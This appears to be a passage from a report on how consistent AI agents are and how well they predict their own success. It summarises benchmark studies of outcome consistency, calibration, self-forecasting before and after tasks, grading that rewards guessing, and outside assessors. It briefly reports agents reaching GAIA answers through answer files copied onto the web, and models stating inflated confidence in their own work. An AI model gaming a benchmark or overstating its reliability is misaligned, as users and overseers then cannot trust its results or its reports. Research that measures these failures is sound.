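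Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the model supported it. Results still varied, because rounding errors and server load can change which word a model picks when two are almost equally likely. The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite every request five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typos. In other runs, a program injected timeouts and server errors into the agent's tool calls, or renamed data fields and changed date formats. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100.

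The study's measure of outcome consistency is

C = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. Suppose an airline agent correctly approves the same refund request in three runs out of five. Then p̂ is 0.6 and the task scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. Four successes score 0.36, and five score 1, as do five failures.

An early preprint miscalculated this score. Its formula overstated the spread of the five results by a quarter, which gave every task with mixed results a negative score that the program then raised to zero. The reported score was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Four readers independently spotted the mistake, and the project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, shows the corrected scores. The team also closed several ways agents could reach GAIA's answers, including copies of the answer file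 on the web. In late November 2026 the tracker still covered the same 15 agents, so it had no figures for GPT-6 Astra or other models released since May.

### How often a second attempt would help

Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives corrected consistency scores between 0.58 and 0.84. One of the agents tied for the highest score for consistency succeeds on only 12.9 per cent of the questions. Its runs usually agree because it fails on most questions.

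The success rate and the consistency score together give the share of failures that would succeed on a retry. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 has a success rate of 62.8 per cent and a consistency score of 0.60. With five runs per task, the chance that one run fails and another run of the same task succeeds is (1 − C)/4 × 5/4, or 12.5 per cent. (The factor of 5/4 corrects for the small number of runs, since five tosses of a fair coin score 0.2 on average when the true value is 0.) Since 37.2 per cent of runs fail, about one failure in three would succeed on a retry. The share would be 63 per cent for a coin-toss assistant with the same success rate and zero for an unlabelled assistant, so GPT-5.5 is about halfway between them. METR's split of GPT-5's two-hour tasks into thirds implies that one failure in six would succeed on a retry.

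The most successful agent on GAIA has a success rate of 79.2 per cent and a consistency score of 0.84. If it retried the tasks it failed, it would succeed on about a quarter of them and fail the rest again. If a perfect check identified GPT-5.5's failures, retrying each one once would raise its success rate on GAIA from 63 to about 75 per cent.

Rabanser and colleagues consider consistent failure much easier to manage, because developers can find the failing tasks and add safeguards for them. As with the unlabelled assistant, this helps mainly when the same tasks recur.

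Agents tended to use the same types of action from run to run, but in a different order. The time and money they spent also varied, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to reach a solution. The comparison between models is imperfect because those built to reason at length don't let users set the temperature, so they ran at their default settings.

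### Did reliability improve?

The main finding is that success rates rose substantially over 24 months of model releases, while reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. It is measured by an index that averages consistency, predictability (how well stated confidence matches results) and robustness (how little the success rate drops when the task is changed). Across both benchmarks, the 15 agents score between 0.69 and 0.87 on the index, and their success rates range from 17 to 80 per cent.

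Part of that contrast comes from how the index is built. Two of the three robustness scores, which make up two ninths of the index, were already close to their maximum for most agents and could hardly rise. The index also includes the order of an agent's actions and how much it spends, which may not matter to someone who only wants a correct answer. The separate measures are more informative, as a comparison of two OpenAI models released about four months apart shows.

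| | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 33% | 63% | 60% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Success kept after rewording | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The τ-bench column for GPT-5.2 comes from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the success rates for GPT-5.5 come from Princeton's *Agent* page for that model. GPT-5.5's other τ-bench figures were calculated, and GPT-5.2's GAIA scores identified, from averages over both benchmarks, so the last digit may be slightly off. GPT-5.5's success rate on GAIA is nearly double GPT-5.2's, but its consistency has barely changed. Calibration and tolerance of rewording improved on both benchmarks.

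The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, so GPT-5.5's 0.88 on GAIA means its confidence was off by 12 percentage points on average. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably in recent models, with Anthropic's Claude models the best. Some of this improvement may have happened without any gain in self-knowledge, because success rates rose towards the confidence that overconfident agents were already claiming. For example, an agent that always claims 90 per cent confidence scores 0.60 when it is right half of the time and 0.90 when it is right 80 per cent of the time. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 on GAIA with a success rate of only 33 per cent, so its average confidence was at most about 52 per cent.

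Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks also improved calibration. When a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently solves the task correctly is marked wrong, which makes it look overconfident.

Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, improved in recent models on τ-bench but stayed flat or got worse on GAIA. The most successful agent on GAIA has the lowest AUROC there, 0.57, while the one that succeeds on only 12.9 per cent of questions has 0.73. The weaker agent is overconfident by about 60 points, but its confidence is a better guide to which of its answers are right. Discrimination matters more when a user is choosing which answers to rely on, because the user can correct for constant overconfidence.

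The improvement on τ-bench started from a low level. The paper's plots show that, for most models, accepting only the most confident results there worked no better than accepting results at random, though it worked modestly better for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. The sample is also small. An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has only about 26 failed runs across 26 tasks, many of them on the same few tasks, so its AUROC could easily be off by 0.1.

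All these ratings came after the attempt. They could help a user decide which outputs to check, but they don't show whether an agent can tell beforehand which tasks to accept. Other experiments have tested whether it can.

### Rewording and faults

The agents handled technical faults well but casual phrasing much less well. On GAIA, they kept between 66 and 100 per cent of their success rate when GPT-4o reworded the questions. One agent with a success rate of 68.5 per cent kept 77 per cent of it, so it got about 53 per cent of the reworded questions right. The drop was usually smaller on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the narrow choice of actions in airline bookings, where a slight misreading often leads to the same step as a correct reading. On the open web, a slight misreading can lead an agent to run an entirely different search.

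A user who has confirmed that an agent can do a task may therefore have confirmed it only for one wording. Reusing the tested request as a template would make the result more likely to carry over. However, some of the loss may come from errors in GPT-4o's rewording. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve all the information, but the only filter the paper describes removed rewordings shorter than ten characters. If GPT-4o dropped a detail and the agent failed as a result, the failure counted against the agent.

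The good results on faults are weaker evidence than they seem. The program triggered a fault in 20 per cent of calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retried the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of recovery. Errors would reach the agent in only about 2 per cent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so many runs would contain no visible fault.

### Random errors and systematic errors

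Pass/fail results treat five different wrong answers as perfect consistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, looked at the wrong answers too. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

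error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats, such as a tendency to choose the same wrong option in a multiple-choice test. Variance is the part that changes from run to run. Error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error over a set of questions. It is 0 if every error is systematic and 1 if every error is random.

The simplest case is a single test that a program passes with probability p. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives p. Over many tests, the ratio is the chance that a test which has just failed would pass on a rerun. This is the same quantity as the one-in-three figure for GPT-5.5 on GAIA. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of this ratio based on the distance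 between probability distributions (Kullback-Leibler divergence), and two other versions gave similar results.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. When the researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned or how many actions it took, the share of the error that was random rose with length in every setting. The models mostly reasoned longer on harder questions, so their mistakes were more erratic on hard questions than on easy ones.

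Hägele and colleagues also compared runs of the same question, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. They split each question's runs at the median length and found that errors in the longer half were substantially more random, although the success rate was about the same in both halves. An unusually long run is therefore little reason to think the answer is wrong, but some reason to expect a different answer from another attempt. Cutting the reasoning short would not necessarily help, because giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share of their errors. The long runs may be those in which the model was already having trouble.

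Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions but stayed as random or became more random on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. If that trend holds for stronger systems, users will still see random failures on hard tasks after easy tasks have become dependable. This is an extrapolation, since the models date from 2025 and the largest Qwen3 model had 32 billion parameters.

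Rabanser and colleagues found no such regular pattern on GAIA, where consistency rose with difficulty for some agents and fell for others. Both studies can be right, because they measure different things. An agent that fails a hard question five times with five different answers gets a perfect consistency score in one study and a large random share in the other. Different wrong answers are less dangerous to users than the same wrong answer five times, because anyone who asks twice will see that something is wrong.

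### How many nines?

One objection to this research is that reliability will stop mattering once success rates are high enough, because an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can claim complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but reply that current ones are far from perfect and that researchers will keep writing harder tests. In *New Paper*, a post accompanying the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that high-stakes autonomous work needs a success rate of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent before unpredictable failures stop being a problem. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it.

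Whether a job needs that many nines depends on the loss from an undetected error. In the earlier example, with an hour's task, a 15-minute check and a loss of 600 minutes, a user should stop checking once the assistant is right about 97 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, accepting every answer unchecked would lose an average of six minutes per task, and knowing in advance which answers were wrong could save little more than five of those minutes. The objection is right for work like this. With the same check, the threshold rises to 99.9 per cent when an undetected error loses about 250 hours, and to 99.999 per cent when it loses about 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of one person's work.

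Deleting a company's production database could plausibly cost that much, and so could a dosing error or a fault in an industrial plant. The reply holds for actions like these when nobody can review or undo them. It also applies where small errors add up. An agent that processes 10,000 refunds a day gets 100 of them wrong at 99 per cent reliability and one every ten days at 99.999 per cent. A long job needs similar reliability if every step has to go right and the agent cannot repair its mistakes, because a job of 100 steps at 99 per cent each succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. For drafts, searches and code that a good set of tests will catch, 99.9 per cent is far more than most users need.

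Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish tools that assist a person from agents that act alone. They write that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10 per cent of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. However, the failure rate that is tolerable in an assistant falls quickly if the person checking its work misses errors, as the worked example showed.

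Their forecast is weaker than their argument about stakes. A straight line through the preprint's scores would have reached perfect reliability in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect each further nine of reliability (going from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, for example) to be as hard to gain as the one before, but they don't test this. Very high reliability would also be hard to prove. By the rule used earlier, showing that an agent succeeds more than 99.9 per cent of the time takes about 3,000 checked successes without a failure, and showing more than 99.999 per cent takes about 300,000.

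### Two benchmarks and one way of running them

GAIA and the airline tasks cover a small part of what people ask of assistants. Both have answers that a program can score, and the researchers stopped the agents after ten minutes on a GAIA question and five on an airline task. The results don't measure how consistently an agent writes a report, advises a client or works for a day on a large program, where an early slip can affect everything after it. The airline benchmark also has so few tasks that each one accounts for almost 4 percentage points of the score, as large as many of the differences between models ranked next to each other.

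For each benchmark, the study also used a single scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. A scaffold can cause failures that look like the model's own. When the team audited theirs, they found that a missing component had made agents fail every GAIA task involving an Excel file. Such failures recur on every run, so retrying would not have revealed that the model might have been able to do the work. Rabanser and colleagues have not yet tested widely used coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whose results may be quite different.

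Some of the variation may also come from outside the agent. The simulated airline customer can phrase things differently between conversations, and web pages change between runs. The scores still describe what a user would experience, but these differences make them a poor measure of randomness in the model.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. They would say an agent behaved reliably if it recognised a gap in its reasoning and passed the case to a person, whereas GAIA's exact-match scoring counts a missing answer as a failure. They also call for retesting whatever a change to the model, prompt or tools may have affected. A company that wants to know whether its agent fails the same tasks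 each time would therefore have to run its own tasks repeatedly on the system it uses, and do so again after an update.

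## Tests of self-prediction: can a model say which tasks it will get right?

Suppose a model states a 70 per cent chance of success on every task. Half of its tasks are type A and half are type B, and it succeeds on 95 per cent of type A and 45 per cent of type B. Its overall success rate is 70 per cent, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it is underconfident by 25 points on type A and overconfident by 25 points on type B. Its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every task the same score and so cannot rank the tasks it gets right above those it gets wrong.

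Calculating calibration separately for each type of task exposes the problem. A model that stated 95 per cent for type A and 45 per cent for type B would be calibrated on both types and have an AUROC of about 0.80. The two models also differ in their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The constant forecast scores 0.21 and the one that separates the types scores 0.15. Always stating the overall success rate p gives a score of p(1 − p), so a self-forecast that scores above this is less accurate than a single average.

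The value of telling the two types of task apart depends on how long a check takes. In the earlier worked example, a task takes an hour and an undetected error loses 600 minutes. If a check takes 40 minutes, a user who believes the constant forecast will check everything and spend an average of 58 minutes per task. A user who can tell the types apart will accept type A unchecked, do type B by hand, and spend an average of 45 minutes. If a check takes 15 minutes, both types are worth checking, so telling them apart saves no time.

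### Asking a model whether it knows the answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced two ways of asking a model about its own knowledge. Their models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, are long obsolete, but later researchers still use the approach.

For the first measure, P(True), the model answers a question, then receives the question again with its answer and labels that answer true or false. The probability it gives to "true" is its confidence. Answers that scored above 50 per cent were right far more often than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped further on short factual answers and arithmetic, but less on code and mathematical word problems.

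The model gives the second measure, P(IK), short for "I know", before it answers. The researchers had the model answer each of a large set of trivia questions 30 times, then trained it to predict what share of its answers to each question would be right. On new trivia questions, the largest model's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training, the AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. When the researchers trained the model on all of these tasks except the word problems, the AUROC rose to 0.88 on Python, 0.85 on last words and even 0.75 on word problems.

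Calibration carried over less well than discrimination. On arithmetic, the model trained only on trivia ranked questions very well, but its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, which fell to 0.04 after training on arithmetic. On last-word prediction, it gave low forecasts for nearly every question. A user therefore could not assume that confidence figures that were accurate for one kind of question would be accurate for another.

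These AUROCs somewhat overstate how well the forecasts predict a single attempt, because they measure how well the forecasts separate questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. Much of the signal may also have come from how hard the questions are for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, and found that each was only somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's.

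### Contracts worth a dollar

A model can answer a trivia question in seconds, so a user loses little by letting it try. Forecasts matter more when an attempt takes a lot of time or money. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta forecast their own success before or during programming work.

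In the first experiment, each model saw 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and stated its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The researchers separately measured whether it could. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, as measured by AUROC. Newer and more capable models were generally no better at predicting their own success, except within Anthropic's Claude family, where overconfidence fell and discrimination seemed to improve from one model to the next.

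In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned a dollar and a wrong one lost a dollar. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and the model could see the earlier offers, its decisions and the results. Accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine offers.

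Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their failures and earned much more on the ninth offer than on the first. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many offers, and its average profit stayed near zero. Most of the successful models' gain came from declining more often, since they became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

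The arithmetic of the contracts shows how that can work. If a model accepts a share a of the solvable tasks and a share b of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per offer is

(a − b)/2 dollars.

A model that accepts every task makes zero profit. Declining at random keeps the profit at zero because it lowers the accepted shares of solvable and unsolvable tasks equally. But if the model is on average more confident about solvable tasks, declining the tasks it is least confident about lowers the share of unsolvable tasks it accepts faster than the share of solvable ones. A model that accepts 70 per cent of the solvable tasks and 30 per cent of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents per offer. The models that improved could already rank tasks to some extent, but at first they accepted too many to make much use of that ability.

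Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were consistent with their forecasts. Each model accepted offers when its stated confidence was above a fairly steady threshold, and showed some aversion to risk. The models made bad decisions because their forecasts were too high. These forecasts stayed above 50 per cent on average even after a run of tasks in which the models had failed half.

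The experiment probably makes learning look easier than it is in ordinary use. The researchers told the models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence and to be more careful. The tasks were also extreme cases, drawn from 271 that all the models tested had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, with small adjustments for two later models. Real workloads contain many tasks in between. For the first two experiments, the researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting the result.

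In the third experiment, which allowed reasoning, ten models tried to repair real software in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. They could make up to 70 tool calls per task and stated their chance of success after every call. Most models' forecasts did not improve as they learned more about a task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, forecasts made after finishing were significantly better at separating successes from failures than those made after the first step.

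The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their ranking of tasks by likely success. Their confidence then rose gradually on the tasks they failed too, and the ranking became worse than at the start. Early confidence would therefore be a better guide than later confidence for someone watching such an agent work. Models trained to reason did no better than the others.

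### Forecasts before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on 100 harder repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes about 107 lines of code across four files. A second agent built on the same model made the forecasts. Before the repair, it could read the task and the code but not run anything. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished repair and estimated the chance that it was correct. In an adversarial version of the review, the researchers told it to search for bugs before giving an estimate.

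| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate, adversarial review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, adversarial review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

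All three models were badly overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro's typical forecast was 99 per cent. Someone who believed it would skip even the 15-minute check in the worked example and, at the true success rate, would lose an average of 468 minutes per task.

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better in forecasts made before the work than in reviews made after it. This difference is suggestive at best, because there were only 100 tasks and at most 35 successes. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after. For Claude Opus 4.5, it runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 after. Still, it is surprising that seeing the finished repair did not clearly help.

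Kaddour and colleagues think that a plausible repair distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, it estimated a 45 per cent chance of success and gave the main risk as not knowing the exact name of an internal setting. Its estimate rose to 82 per cent after it had seen a tidy repair, but the repair failed.

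As Claude Opus 4.5 worked through its tasks, its estimates of success became better calibrated but worse at separating successes from failures. Its average estimate was 58 per cent a quarter of the way through, 37 per cent at the halfway point and 17 per cent at three quarters. The true success rate was 27 per cent, so the average estimate went from 31 points too high to 10 points too low. Over the same period AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, because confidence dropped by 46 points on the tasks that ended in success and by only 38 on those that ended in failure. A user who stopped the agent when its confidence fell would have been at least as likely to stop a good run as a bad one.

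The adversarial review cut overconfidence for every model, but it cost 52 cents per task compared with 23. It sometimes found real faults. For example, one repair to a library catalogue, which turned out to fail, added a new field to a list. The ordinary review gave it an 85 per cent chance of being correct. The adversarial reviewer traced the code further and gave it 25 per cent, because another function would still leave the field out of the results.

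For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the adversarial instructions lowered confidence by about 12 points on failed repairs and 11 on successful ones. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert stated confidence into the success rate observed at that level, reduced the average calibration error of the ordinary reviews to 1 point, compared with 30 for the adversarial ones. This rescaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it cannot change the AUROC or add information about which repairs are right.

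With the other two models, the adversarial review lowered confidence more on failures than on successes. The drops were 16 and 8 points for Claude Opus 4.5, and 18 and 5 points for Gemini 3 Pro. This would make confidence better at distinguishing successes from failures, but neither model's difference is statistically significant.

Rescaling can still help a user decide whether to use the agent for this kind of work. In the worked example with a 40-minute check, a user given a forecast of 73 per cent would delegate the task and check the result, which takes 79 minutes on average if the true success rate is 35 per cent. Given a corrected forecast of 35 per cent, the user would do the task by hand in 60 minutes. But fitting the curve requires results from similar tasks, and a user who has those also knows the average success rate. For these three models, that average would have been a better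 forecast than the models' own. Always forecasting the average gives Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, while the best scores Kaddour and colleagues obtained by any method of questioning were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models rarely decline or admit doubt because of the way developers test them. If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and declining earns zero. Even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right therefore raises the expected score. A model that admits uncertainty will score lower than an otherwise identical one that always guesses, and developers who select models by their scores will favour the one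 that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench and several sets of exam-style questions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale. It may give "I don't know" partial credit, but possibly less than it gives an answer with some false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few special tests of honesty cannot outweigh the effect of this scoring, and that the main benchmarks must change.

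Their remedy is to announce a confidence target t with each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. A target of 50 per cent means a penalty of 1, a target of 75 per cent a penalty of 3, and a target of 90 per cent a penalty of 9. Some human exams, such as the American Mathematics Competitions and earlier versions of the SAT, have used penalties or credit for blanks in the same way.

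This is Chow's rule from classifier theory, written as an exam. In the worked example, a user who cannot check outputs gains 60 minutes from a correct one and loses 540 from a wrong one, compared with working by hand, so the penalty is 9 and the confidence target is 90 per cent. If a 15-minute check is available, an output that nobody will check needs a target of about 97 per cent, with a penalty of 35. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the use, and say that stating the target explicitly allows one model to do well across uses.

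The argument shows which strategy scores best under ordinary grading, but not how much of models' actual behaviour comes from that grading. The paper reports no experiments that train a model under the new rules. The argument explains guessing better than it explains inflated forecasts, because a model could guess at every question and still report, when asked, that its guess has a 10 per cent chance of being right.

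Barkan and colleagues' contracts nearly test the remedy, because gaining a dollar for a success and losing one for a failure is equivalent to a confidence target of 50 per cent. The models responded sensibly to the penalty given their forecasts, but several accepted far too many tasks because those forecasts were too high. Announcing a penalty is therefore not enough for such models. Training with penalties might correct the forecasts, but a model that cannot tell which of its answers are more likely to be right can reduce its errors only by giving up correct answers in the same proportion.

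Some newer benchmarks penalise confident mistakes. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, stated a probability for each answer, and were ranked by Brier score, where lower is better. A wrong answer given with full confidence scores 1, the worst possible, while a wrong answer given with 25 per cent confidence scores 0.06. Guessing among the four options and stating 25 per cent each time scores 0.19 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367, although it was among the newest models.

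One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. On this small test, the person got fewer questions right than Gemini 3.1 Pro (70.5 per cent against 82.7) but was better at telling which answers to trust. If each had stated their average accuracy as their confidence on every question, the person would have scored 0.21 and Gemini 0.14. Varying their confidence between questions halved the person's score and cut Gemini's by a little over a quarter.

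The results also varied by type of question. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on calculations. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about physical puzzles and about finding a particular word in a well-known book. Models were generally underconfident on questions that the test's designers considered unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They tended to state 25 per cent confidence but were right much more often. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types. Underconfidence leads users to check outputs that were safe to accept, which wastes time but usually does much less harm than missing an error.

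Other benchmarks test whether a model declines to answer. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of unanswerable questions, showed that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining. In *ConfidenceBench*, more reasoning did not worsen GPT-5's score for stated confidence, which was 0.141 at the low reasoning setting and about 0.12 at the two higher ones.

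### Newer models on different kinds of task

Rabanser and colleagues found calibration improving in recent models on their two benchmarks, but other results from 2026 show that the size of the error still depends heavily on the task. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared 12 models' ratings of their own ability with their accuracy on a standard and a hard set of questions. OpenAI's model was off by less than half a point on the standard set but overconfident by 43 points on the hard one. Anthropic's was underconfident by 8 points on the standard set and overconfident by 17 on the hard one. All 12 shifted towards overconfidence on the hard set, so several could have looked well calibrated on a test that mixed in enough easy questions.

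The same thing happened with agents that type commands into a computer. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had three models forecast their success from the task description alone, then ran each task 32 times. The table includes the largest model and the most overconfident one, along with two tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Task | Average stated chance | Actual success |
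|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Command-line tasks, easier set | 86% | 73% |
| GLM-5.2 | Command-line tasks, harder set | 77% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command-line tasks, easier set | 80% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command-line tasks, harder set | 63% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Research questions, answers given at least 90% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open mathematical conjectures | 62% | 10% |

The models all gave lower command-line forecasts on the harder set, but the forecasts fell by less than the success rates did. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models whose weights are public, had the smallest error, but its Brier score of 0.21 on the easier set is no better than it would have got by forecasting 73 per cent for every task.

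Two tasks show how much the accuracy of the forecasts varies. On one, both models' forecasts were a good guide. Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18 per cent chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96 per cent and succeeded 29 times. On the other, both forecast 88 per cent, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. Qwen3.5-9B's forecast may have reflected how easy the task sounded rather than what the model could do.

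Qwen3.5-9B was also poor at judging its finished work. When it picked the most promising of its 32 attempts at each of the easier tasks, the success rate rose from 42 to 54 per cent. Perfect selection would have raised it to 85 per cent, because at least one attempt succeeded on that share of the tasks.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six laboratories, reports GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence on research questions. When the evidence was harder to find, the model gave 118 of its 123 answers at least 90 per cent confidence, and 81 per cent of those were right. A user who accepted only these answers would have raised the success rate from 79 to just 81 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. Low confidence was a useful warning of error, but most errors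 came without it. Across the six laboratories, 72 per cent of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 per cent or more, and only 9 per cent had one below 50.

The largest gap in the table comes from mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state the chance for each. They removed 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87, but it solved 9, with proofs that a program could check.

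The forecasts were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75 per cent chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems should have started with the ones the model rated highest, but expected about one success in four rather than three in four.

The model's overconfidence may be larger here than on problems somebody else picked, because it chose the problems by its own forecasts, which favours those where it most overestimated its chances. The AUROC is based on nine successes. One method solved two of them and another solved three, so there were only about six separate breakthroughs, and the true AUROC could easily be 0.1 or 0.2 higher or lower. Khaitan and colleagues also gave the model no fixed budget, so the results don't measure its chances of success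 in a single session.

A forecast can also have a high AUROC because it ranks different tasks well, even if it can't tell which attempts at the same task will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured these two abilities separately, which most studies don't do, using small, older Qwen2.5 agents on household chores in a text-based simulation. Early in a run, the agents' confidence had an AUROC of about 0.83 across different tasks, but at most about 0.61 among attempts at the same task, little better than chance. Over whole runs, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the agents' stated confidence did. Such confidence can help a user decide which tasks to hand over, but it is little help in deciding whether a particular attempt has gone wrong and is worth repeating.

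## Tests of outside predictors and automatic checks

Models' forecasts of their own success are often wrong, so researchers have also looked for other ways to sort good work from bad. An assessor is a second model, usually much smaller, that learns from a record of the tasks a system got right and wrong and forecasts the result of a new task before the system attempts it. Automatic checks come after the attempt, when a program runs tests on the output or verifies a proof, or another AI reviews the work. An assessor can save the user both the attempt and the check, but it can base its forecast only on the task, not on the output.

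### Learning from past successes and failures

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) sets up a standard test for assessors. It records how 41 language models answered individual questions from MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. An assessor trains on some of the questions, each marked right or wrong for a particular model, and then forecasts that model's results on the rest. The assessor is not allowed to use the model's answers, so it can make a forecast before the model attempts a question, and a persuasive wrong answer cannot mislead it.

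The researchers' own assessors are simple. Each one turns a question's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its wording or meaning, and then uses a standard statistical classifier to convert those numbers into a probability of success. The researchers combined four kinds of embedding with three classifiers for each of 41 models, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor.

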